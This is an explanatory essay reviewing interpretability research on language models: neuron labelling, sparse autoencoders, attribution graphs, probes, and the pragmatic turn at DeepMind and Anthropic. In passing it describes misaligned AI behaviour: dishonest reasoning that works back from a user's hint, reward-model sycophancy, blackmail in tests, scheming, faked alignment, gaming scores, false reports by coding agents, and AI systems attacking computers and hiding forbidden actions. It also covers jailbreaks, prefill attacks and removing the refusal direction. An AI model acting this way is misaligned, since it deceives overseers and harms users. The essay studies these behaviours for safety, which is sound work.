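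In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that the field had been too pessimistic about existing networks. When researchers first studied the last layer of the model InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that others had since developed for different reasons. In the retrained model, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

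Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the cause, the smallest versions should have been the most tangled, because they had the fewest neurons to spare. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's tangled neurons, though the cleanest results again come from retrained models, and the original architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it.

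Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function. Another 7% had two related functions, and the researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He thinks much of the apparent mixing of functions comes from neurons that start responding to new inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

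Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. Someone who counts every chain of associations as one job will find very few neurons with two jobs, so the claim needs tests that do not rely on a person's sense of what belongs together.

Several researchers doubted that the essay changed much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on MIT Technology Review's reporting. Jacob Hilton, who had released AlgZoo, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture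 significantly. He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because Cammarata was counting neurons with one main function, whereas Hilton was estimating how much of a model's workings anyone understands. Someone can know what most of the neurons in a model do individually and still not understand how they work together.

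### Testing the neurons

Potts's complaint that the essay was a hunch has been weaker since November, when Goodfire published a technical companion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. By this measure, most of the model's computation on any token seems to go through a fairly small share of its neurons.

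They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly lenient test, since even a vague description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text.
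- The researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The test closely resembles Gao's proposed measure of feature quality, and it shows that the descriptions capture much of what matters about a neuron, though clearly not everything.
- The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is probably the best evidence of the three, because the descriptions had to work on text that the researchers had not already collected.

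These tests also help with the problem Méloux and colleagues raised, that standard methods can find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. A label that only sounds right would be unlikely to predict activations this well.

The sparsity finding looks weaker when one compares models of different sizes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that posts as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the increase in error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. inneratom-ai also noted that Goodfire had left one always-active part of its model untouched. With that part included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, more than twice the share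 that the headline figure suggests.

Someone explaining a prediction has to deal with the number of neurons involved, not their share of the total. The 286,000 neurons handle everything the model is doing at that point in the text, so a circuit for one simple task should need far fewer. Still, larger models will give researchers more neurons to sort through, even if every neuron is perfectly clear.

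Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that is active in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description based only on what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

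Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Both results support Cammarata's view. Facts were more spread out. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

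### Labelling a neuron and explaining a behaviour

A label describes what one component responds to or what it adds to the output. To explain a behaviour, researchers have to show which components produce the answer, how they use one another's outputs, and what would change the result. Good labels make this easier, but they can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues began their study, induction heads already had a well-tested label as heads that help the model continue a repeated sequence. Someone who relied on that label would have misunderstood their part in the circuit for Mary and John, where later heads use their output to locate the first John.

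The neuron that promotes "John" raises a similar problem. Its label is now correct but does not explain how the model arrived at "John" as the answer. Explaining that would require tracing the neuron's inputs back through earlier layers.

Neuron labels also cover only part of the network. The neurons in these studies belong to MLPs, while the circuit that Wang and colleagues described contains only attention heads. A perfect set of neuron labels for GPT-2 Small would therefore add little to their account of the circuit, though it would help with what they left unexplained.

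Some researchers are using neurons to get from labels to explanations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAEs do, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. Tigges and colleagues also worked out a neuron's role partly by tracing which neurons drive it and which ones use its output. Neither approach requires training a new, sparse model. If these approaches prove reliable, researchers could study an easy behaviour such as year completion directly in a large modern model, without working their way up from GPT-1. They could also find out whether a method that fails on deception in that model fails on something simple too.

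Labels can be useful before anyone has an explanation, because an auditor may only need to know where to look, and a decent label is enough for that. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search and worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

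In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters, a pseudonymous critic of Goodfire's work, suggests holding explanations to a higher standard by asking whether they predict a model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would. The critic wants the neuron descriptions tested on unfamiliar material, such as gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The explanation of the bracket circuit passes a test of this kind, because someone who knew that the model was taking an average would expect it to lose track of the brackets in a long nested list, while someone who had only read the list would not.

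## Whether methods built on easy behaviours work on hard ones

The build-up approach also assumes that tools developed on easy behaviours will work on hard ones. There is a simple reason to doubt this. Researchers don't choose easy behaviours at random. They choose ones that suit the methods they already have, where the answer is a single token, two prompts can differ by one word, and a small part of the network does most of the work. The objection is:

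1. A method that succeeds on an easy behaviour may succeed because of the properties that make the behaviour easy.
2. Hard behaviours lack those properties.
3. Success on easy behaviours is therefore weak evidence that the method will succeed on hard ones.

If the objection is right, the methods may still work on hard behaviours, but researchers can't find out by collecting more successes on easy ones.

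### The exchange under Nanda's walkthrough

Neel Nanda and a commenter argued about this in late 2022, soon after Wang and colleagues published the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. They were responding to Nanda's video *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, in which he goes through the paper with three of its authors. The commenter thought we should expect this sort of work to succeed even if nobody will be able to tell whether a future AI is deceiving them. Nanda agreed that the data so far fitted two hypotheses equally well: that mechanistic interpretability will scale up until it can identify deception in some future GPT, or that it will work on easy problems and fail totally on hard ones. But he took the circuit as evidence that the field would work really well.

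Nanda's two statements sound contradictory, but they are consistent. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the methods scale, $L$ the hypothesis that they work only on easy problems, and $D$ the data. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two hypotheses after seeing the data:

$$\frac{P(S\mid D)}{P(L\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid S)}{P(D\mid L)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(L)}$$

If the data are equally likely on both hypotheses, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Both hypotheses can still become more likely if the data count against a third, that the methods fail even on easy problems. Suppose someone gives each of the three a one-in-three chance and then sees a success that rules out the third. They should now give each of the other two a one-in-two chance. They are more confident than before that the methods scale, but they should think it equally likely that the methods fail on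 everything hard.

The commenter thought most of this gain should have come earlier, because neuroscientists had already worked out circuits such as the one toads use to detect prey. They conceded that the toad analogy was weak.

Nanda then asked what evidence would show that mechanistic understanding is enough for understanding deception. The commenter imagined extending ROME, a technique that edits a fact by changing a single MLP layer, to larger parts of a network. They would count it as strong evidence if people could understand the result mechanistically and the work required grew more slowly than the range of examples. They would count it as evidence against this if each new behaviour turned out to be an unrelated problem, or if the easy behaviours ran out.

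This test is useful because researchers can run it without first solving deception. But $C(n)/n$ could also fall because they keep explaining behaviours of the same easy kind, so the test is informative only if the behaviours get harder. One discouraging sign in the walkthrough was GPT-Neo, which Nanda listed among his ideas for further projects. It is the same size as GPT-2 Small but solves the task about Mary and John by chaining MLPs together. Someone who had explained 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small would probably have to redo much of the work for GPT-Neo.

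The commenter also predicted that, for questions as complicated as deception, methods that provide more mechanistic clarity would be less useful.

### Why a method can stop working

In year completion, one forward pass produces the answer, and the same prompt always gives the same probabilities. A model that reasons in text before it answers instead draws each token at random according to its probabilities, adds the token to its input and runs again, often thousands of times. A circuit can explain why a token was likely at one step, but the final answer also depends on which tokens the model drew.

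*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak that gets Claude 3.5 Haiku to start explaining how to make a bomb before it detects that it is doing so. At one word early in the explanation, the model broke off in about 30% of continuations. A complete account of the computation up to that word could explain why the rate was about 30%, but not why the model broke off or carried on in a particular run.

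Long reasoning also causes problems for simpler tools. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) is about attribution, which traces an answer back to the parts of the prompt that mattered. Researchers built existing attribution tools for short answers. On long reasoning, these tools become extremely slow and tend to attribute the answer to the model's intermediate reasoning instead of the prompt. The paper introduces FlashTrace, a method that is fast and accurate on long reasoning. However, attribution shows only which inputs mattered, not what the network did with them.

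Part of an agent's computation happens outside the network, because the output of each command becomes part of the agent's next input. Suppose a researcher patches one activation early in a coding session to see whether it influenced the final report. The agent might then open a different file and get different output, after which the original and patched sessions no longer line up token by token. The researcher can avoid this by holding the transcript fixed and studying a single decision, such as the sentence claiming that the tests passed. But the cause may lie in an earlier step, which this method doesn't test. Another option is to use units larger than tokens. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme described several early ideas, including SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation.

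Ablation measures a component's importance by how much worse the model gets without it, so it underestimates that importance when another component compensates for the loss. This happened when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers. Many people suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

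One commenter on the walkthrough looked for compensation in GPT-Neo, which its developers reportedly trained without dropout. Four attention heads in one layer behaved like induction heads. Disabling one of them made the model's predictions worse. Disabling any of the other three improved predictions while the first was working, but disabling those three once it was off made predictions worse. The commenter had the impression that compensation still happens without dropout, but to a lesser extent. If a researcher disables a component suspected of causing deception and nothing changes, they cannot tell whether the component was irrelevant or whether something replaced it.

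Another weakness of methods based on SAEs is that they only approximate the activations they rewrite. Whatever they leave out has no label, and it may be the part that matters. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capitals. The model refused, but on the scrambled words their tool showed almost nothing except unexplained error, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. The tool learns from ordinary text, so such errors are most likely on unusual inputs, which people often use when trying to get around a model's safety training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the approximation error shows no sign of going away. The team behind it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and still could not say how small the error would have to be.

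Compensation and approximation error already occur with easy behaviours, so researchers can study them there and check their answers. Sampling and agent runs don't come up when the answer is a single token. To prepare for them, supporters of the build-up approach would need a different kind of easy behaviour, such as an agent counting the files in a folder over several steps. That task is still well defined and easy to score, but it involves many forward passes and the use of a computer.

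### An easy behaviour in a large model

Studying an easy behaviour in a much larger model can show how much of the difficulty comes from size alone. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, did this with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. They set aside how the model knew the facts and studied how it got from the text of the right answer to the letter in front of it. This step is harder than it sounds. A model from the same family with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while Chinchilla scored 68%.

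Lieberum and colleagues measured how strongly each component pushed the output directly towards the right letter. Out of more than 5,000 attention heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive push. As a check, they ran the model on one question and patched in the activations of these 45 components from a question with a different answer, which recovered most of the model's performance on the second question. In their rough account of how the parts work together, some heads gather information from the text of the correct answer, and later "correct letter" heads use it to find the matching letter and copy it to the output.

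Working out what the correct letter heads compute was harder. The researchers guessed that the heads represent positions in a list, so that the model looks for something like "the third item". They could reduce the signals these heads use to choose a letter to three dimensions with no loss of performance, which suggested that the computation was simple. To test their guess, they changed the questions. Using different punctuation between the options made no significant difference, but when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the simplified signals recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads seem to use some general information about position and some that is specific to the usual letters.

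They also wrote the heads' behaviour as a short computer program, but warned that it was correct only to a first approximation. The details it leaves out would probably matter for odd labels such as 1, 2, C and D. Some measurements also conflicted. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the team patched them, and nobody had a satisfying explanation.

The tools for finding the relevant parts worked on a model hundreds of times larger than the ones researchers had practised on, but the tools for working out what those parts represent did not fully succeed. The behaviour was only picking a letter from a list of four, so its difficulty cannot explain why the account fell short. The study covered only the last steps of the circuit, and the team described this kind of manual analysis as very labour-intensive, so the result was not encouraging by the commenter's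 test either.

### Sparse autoencoders and harmful requests

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would show what the parts of a network represent, because an SAE automatically produces a large set of candidate concepts. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting that a user intends harm, a task that someone might care about for its own sake.

They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should be less able to do this and more likely to rely on harm itself.

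The team trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The harmful prompts included requests wrapped in jailbreaks. The harmless ones included alarming text with an innocent instruction, such as to count its words. The unfamiliar test used about 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocent instructions, such as to repeat the text in capitals. The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

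The plain probe scored 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

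In another experiment, they trained plain probes on the SAE's approximation of the activations and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. Using the approximation lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. Someone who tested the SAE only on familiar prompts would have concluded that it preserved nearly everything relevant.

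Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar comparison over a wide variety of datasets and found that SAE probes rarely won. The probes did better on simple datasets, where one feature closely matched the concept, than on subtle ones. Smith and colleagues found that the few published successes that compared SAEs fairly with other methods also often involved simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern that programmers use). Both findings fit the objection. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer SAEs had become better at reconstructing activations, but that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on tasks people care about.

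The DeepMind comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the plain probe benefited from a fix that came from inspecting SAE features. During that inspection, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they corrected this before the final experiments. Otherwise the plain probe might have learned to look for question marks. It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to the SAEs. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, and it depends partly on the labeller's judgment. If so, a probe built from a few features would struggle even with a perfect SAE, but then it is surprising that a plain probe did so well.

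Plain probes, at least, which are about the simplest tool in the field, worked for detecting harmful requests in a model far larger than GPT-2 Small. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as boring but effective. Trained classifiers also generally beat Shone and Dunlap's neurons at detecting harmful text. However, harmful requests are much easier to label than a model's own deception, because people can read a prompt and decide whether it is harmful.

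### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A probe can detect a property without showing how the model arrived at its answer. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to trace the steps in between, and they did so in a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Their method works like this:

1. They train a second network whose features stand in for the model's MLP neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million features.
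2. For each prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the real model and add error terms wherever the second network gets the activations wrong.
3. They draw a graph of which features influence which others, remove the minor ones, and group features with related meanings by hand.
4. They return to the real model and suppress or swap groups of features, to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

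Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a graph of its internal steps led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

The team estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They took their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. But the successes include behaviours that matter for safety.

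One was dishonest reasoning. Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate unaided, by 5. When the user said they had got 4, Claude wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by the 5 in the next step and reporting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely, which supports this account. On a problem that Claude could solve, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and Claude got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

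Lindsey and colleagues also varied the user's suggested answer to the cosine problem, and Claude's reasoning ended up at the new number each time. This experiment, which needs no access to the network, shows that the answer depended on the hint. The graph showed how the hint affected the answer, but not why Claude attended to the hint, because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them.

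The other case was the model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to please reward models. Its training data described biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. The researchers found a feature for these biases and gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a chat. The feature was active on all 100, but on only one when they removed the chat format. Training seems to have tied the idea of these biases to the model's role as an assistant, so the idea was present whatever the user asked about.

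Suppressing this feature and a few related ones changed the model's behaviour. The model often ended a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself, one of the supposed preferences. In one example, suppression cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In another, the model answered a question about law schools and then added irrelevant advice, telling the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppression cut these to 6% and 0%. The chocolate habit depended mostly on a separate route that training had apparently built into how the model handles recipes, and only weakly on the general goal, but suppressing the bias features still changed that answer from chocolate to vegetables.

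This is probably the best evidence that a detailed method can carry over to a hard behaviour. But the researchers knew the model's hidden goal before they started, and they had a clear guess about the dishonest reasoning. One of the people behind the practice audit of the hidden-goal model has also said that semantic search, which matches text by meaning, was a good baseline there. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important computations, so finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

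The method also fails on some easy behaviours. When the model was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed only that the model answered B because of a feature that follows the letter B. It did not show how the model identified the right option, which depends on attention. Lieberum and colleagues had made more progress on this type of question two years earlier with older tools. The graph also misses induction heads, which depend on attention too, though researchers had understood them for years. If a sentence mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model matched the second "Aunt" to the first.

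So success with this method depended more on which part of the network was most important to the behaviour than on whether the behaviour was easy or hard. This counts against a strong version of the objection, that methods work on easy behaviours and fail on hard ones. It is also a problem for the build-up approach, since mastering induction was not necessary for finding the hidden goal with these graphs and would not have prepared anyone to do it.

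The commenter's test gives a mixed result. Once the second network exists, a practised user can often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and get the overall picture within an hour or two, though checking it takes longer. That is much faster than starting a new research project for every behaviour, but it applies only to prompts where the method works, and nobody has shown that the share of such prompts grows as researchers explain more of them.

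More recent work has tried to automate the grouping and labelling. Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026) that the graphs contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts, and that researchers often don't check the labels with interventions. An earlier version of their system worked on short factual prompts to a model with 2 billion parameters, but they had low confidence that it would extend to long reasoning, adversarial prompts or larger models without changes.

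### The refusal direction

The best-known success on a safety-relevant behaviour used a much simpler method than an attribution graph. In 2024, researchers found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. They found the direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, which is much the same idea as comparing two sentences about a war. Nanda and colleagues point out that if the claim is true, removing the direction should make the model comply. It does, which helps people trying to get around a model's safety training as well as researchers.

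In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got results consistent with the earlier finding, but the mechanism they found was more complicated. Several dozen features, in several groups, regularly influenced the model's refusals. Others had already found many independent directions that can each control refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also suspect that the original direction represents harm in general rather than the act of refusing. The first explanation was therefore too simple, but the intervention it suggested still worked in models not designed to be interpretable.

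Refusal matters for safety, but it lacks most of what makes deception hard to study. A list of harmful requests is enough to elicit it. Claude's refusals so often begin with "I", as in "I apologize", that Lindsey and colleagues could study the decision to refuse by looking at that one token. The refusal direction shows that a simple method can carry over from one model to another and from harmless topics to a safety-relevant one, but it is weaker evidence about behaviours that are difficult to elicit or score. Anthropic's steering against evaluation awareness is a harder case, and there too a direction from one pair of contrasting prompts did at least as well as SAEs.

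### Which methods have carried over

Probes and steering vectors have the best record so far. They need contrasting examples of the property, but not a list of the parts that produce it. Probes also avoid two of the problems described above. They read the original activations, so there is no approximation error, and they don't disable anything the network could compensate for. Methods for locating important components carried over to a 70-billion-parameter model, but accounts of what those components compute have carried over only in part. Attribution graphs have so far been most convincing where researchers already had a good idea of the answer. SAEs have been disappointing as detectors, but they are still useful for noticing things nobody had thought to look for, such as the missing question marks in DeepMind's dataset.

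This is roughly what the commenter predicted in 2022. It is a problem for the build-up approach, because the tools that carried over best owe little to the years of detailed work on small circuits. Supporters of the approach can reply that probes and steering vectors leave the hardest questions unanswered. A probe might flag a coding agent's false report, but it would not show why the agent made it. Only a more detailed method could do that, and those methods have had the least time to mature.

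Methods built on easy behaviours had little influence on one well-known case of a hard behaviour in a deployed model, the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. According to Chris Potts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message). As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to detect or fix it. This doesn't show that interpretability would have failed, because it is not clear that anyone tried it. Potts, who wants the field to succeed, thinks researchers should spend more time on problems that matter and less on toy problems that they hope someone else will turn into something useful.

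## The argument for studying hard behaviours now

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, and called on other researchers to work directly on problems that matter for safety. The team argues that capable models now show the behaviours people worry about, that even a partial understanding of those behaviours can be useful, and that researchers can't tell whether they are making progress unless they test their work on a task tied to the real goal.

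Few people would dispute that the behaviours now exist. Researchers had predicted for years that models would show evaluation awareness, the recognition that they are being tested, but saw only minor signs of it before 2025. Models have since also learned to game the scoring of their tasks and to fake agreement with their trainers' aims. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, that researchers could study far more on current models than they could a year earlier. However, DeepMind's team says that most existing techniques work poorly on these behaviours. A supporter of the build-up approach would therefore practise on something easier, but the team prefers to work where existing methods fail because the field needs new ones there.

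The claim about partial understanding fits the team's picture of neural networks. The team suspects that a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help its performance. Researchers have had success with the legible part but have made little progress on the rest. The team's favourite example of partial understanding is a single steering vector that partly suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though nobody understood much of what was happening in the model.

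Whether partial understanding is enough depends on what people want to do with it. Suppose a model puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. Nanda considers this problem tractable, because people mainly need a rigorous case for what happened, why, and whether they should care. Olah wants to show that a model will never lie, and for that researchers can't ignore the parts of the model they haven't explained. Nanda thinks the field has focused too narrowly on ruling out deception like this. So he and Olah disagree about the goals of interpretability as well as its methods.

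The claim about progress comes from the team's experience with SAEs. In early 2024 it lowered their approximation error, but Nanda doesn't think he learned much from this. He learned more once the team started testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where plain probes beat them. The team cut back its SAE research as a result, and doubts it could have made that decision confidently from error scores alone. This is good evidence that approximation error was a poor measure of progress, but it doesn't show that every measure unconnected to safety is equally poor.

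### Why GPT-2 Small needs a special reason

For projects that start from a question rather than a task, the team recommends a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future systems in important ways and looks promising from several points of view. Its examples include the long reasoning of current models, bad behaviour by deployed models, and whether models have goals. It leaves out toy models, GPT-2 Small and models deliberately trained to misbehave, because a researcher exploring one could spend months on a quirk that no frontier model shares. A project that uses these models needs a more convincing account of the goal it serves and the task that will test it.

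This standard makes more sense given the team's view that most findings about today's models won't be directly useful later but can show which methods work. For example, the team helped discover that language models have features for whether they recognise a person or thing. It values this more as evidence that SAEs can reveal things researchers didn't expect than for what it showed about hallucination. A supporter of the build-up approach could share this view of current research but still disagree with the team about whether a tool's success on GPT-2 Small is good evidence that it will work on a frontier model. The disappointing results with SAE probes give DeepMind's team some grounds for doubt.

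The team is equally suspicious of deliberately trained models, although it relies on them elsewhere. One commenter on the post thought such models would often be better proxies than naturally occurring problems, because future AI will differ so much from current AI. The commenter's example was the prefill attack, in which a researcher forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. The attack may work now only because models don't check for it. To test this, researchers could teach a model about prefill attacks and then try one on it.

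A member of the team replied that this was a good use of a trained model because it tests one specific expectation about the future. They were more doubtful about exploring such a model freely in the hope of discovering something true of models in general, and the commenter largely agreed. By the same reasoning, GPT-2 Small is good for checking whether a new method recovers a known circuit, but bad for looking for unexpected results.

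### Catching a schemer, step by step

The team illustrates its procedure with a hypothetical project to catch an AI that is scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while it works towards aims of its own. The steps are roughly these:

1. Say how the work would help. People would be safer if they could catch a scheming AI, but this involves many separate problems and is too broad to work on directly.
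2. Pick one of those problems as the goal, which the team calls a North Star. It might be to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, or to detect when such systems deceive people.
3. Find a proxy task on today's models. For hidden goals, one group can train a model to have a known goal while others, who don't know what it is, try to extract it. For deception, researchers can try to detect lies that models tell without special training, for example when someone asks about tests the model faked.
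4. Try the simplest methods first. Researchers can question the model, read its written reasoning, prefill its answers, train a probe or steer it. They develop something more complicated only if these fail, and compare the new method with the simple ones.
5. Check after about two weeks whether the approach shows signs of working. If it doesn't, try another approach to the same problem, or move to a different problem.

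To judge a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. Both proxies for scheming do poorly on this test. When Anthropic's teams audited the model with a hidden objective, a small fraction of the documents in their dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The team finds it highly unclear whether this would work on a real schemer, which might have acquired its goal without leaving such documents.

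The deception task requires a collection of natural lies and decent grounds for thinking that they are something like deception. The coding agents' false reports show how much work that takes. The team says it would be reasonable not to study lie detection until researchers have better examples. This is a large concession, because deception is one of the main reasons people give for studying hard behaviours now.

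The two-week check is somewhat flexible. A researcher who sees progress can continue, and the team would allow more time for work such as designing new architectures, where results take longer. Gao's sparse models would presumably qualify. For open-ended exploration, the team recommends extending the deadline only once if the researcher has not found a proxy task. One commenter proposed an exception for people who can explain why their goal makes a proxy task hard to find and why the work is still worth doing. A reply accepted this exception, which much of the ambitious programme would need, but called it a high bar.

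### Lindsey's practice: explore first and test afterwards

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic also studied hard behaviours in current models, but it introduced objective tasks much later. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team would try any method that might explain an interesting behaviour, including features, probes, steering and prefilled answers, and Lindsey was wary of focusing too much on objective tasks during that work.

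One of his projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what "the Assistant" is, meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two exploring without a definite aim before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to this character. Only then could they set concrete tasks, such as testing whether holding that direction at a high value made the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for a proxy task.

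A numerical target could also have spoiled the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers began by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often in their tests. If they had then searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they might just have found a way to make the model behave badly. They could safely optimise a vector to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, but the rate of bad behaviour was meaningful only if they did not optimise for it.

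DeepMind's team attributes Lindsey's success partly to good judgement about which leads to follow and partly to access. His team is among the first to look inside each new Claude model and can read private training records, which gives it a good chance of finding something interesting wherever it looks. Most researchers don't have these advantages, so DeepMind's team expects them to need a deadline more than Lindsey does. A researcher who works only with models that everyone has had for a year should probably work to one.

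### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's entire interpretability team had similarly moved away from decomposing whole networks. It now concentrates on monitoring misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Lindsey gives three reasons, all of which concern safety work that Anthropic already needs:

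- **Monitoring.** People may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Investigations.** Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision.
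- **Prediction.** The company wants to anticipate how its training will shape the alignment of future models.

Progress also influenced the change. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text have done better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, in which one copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words and another learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions still became more informative over training in all three Claude models tested. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind,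 though they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

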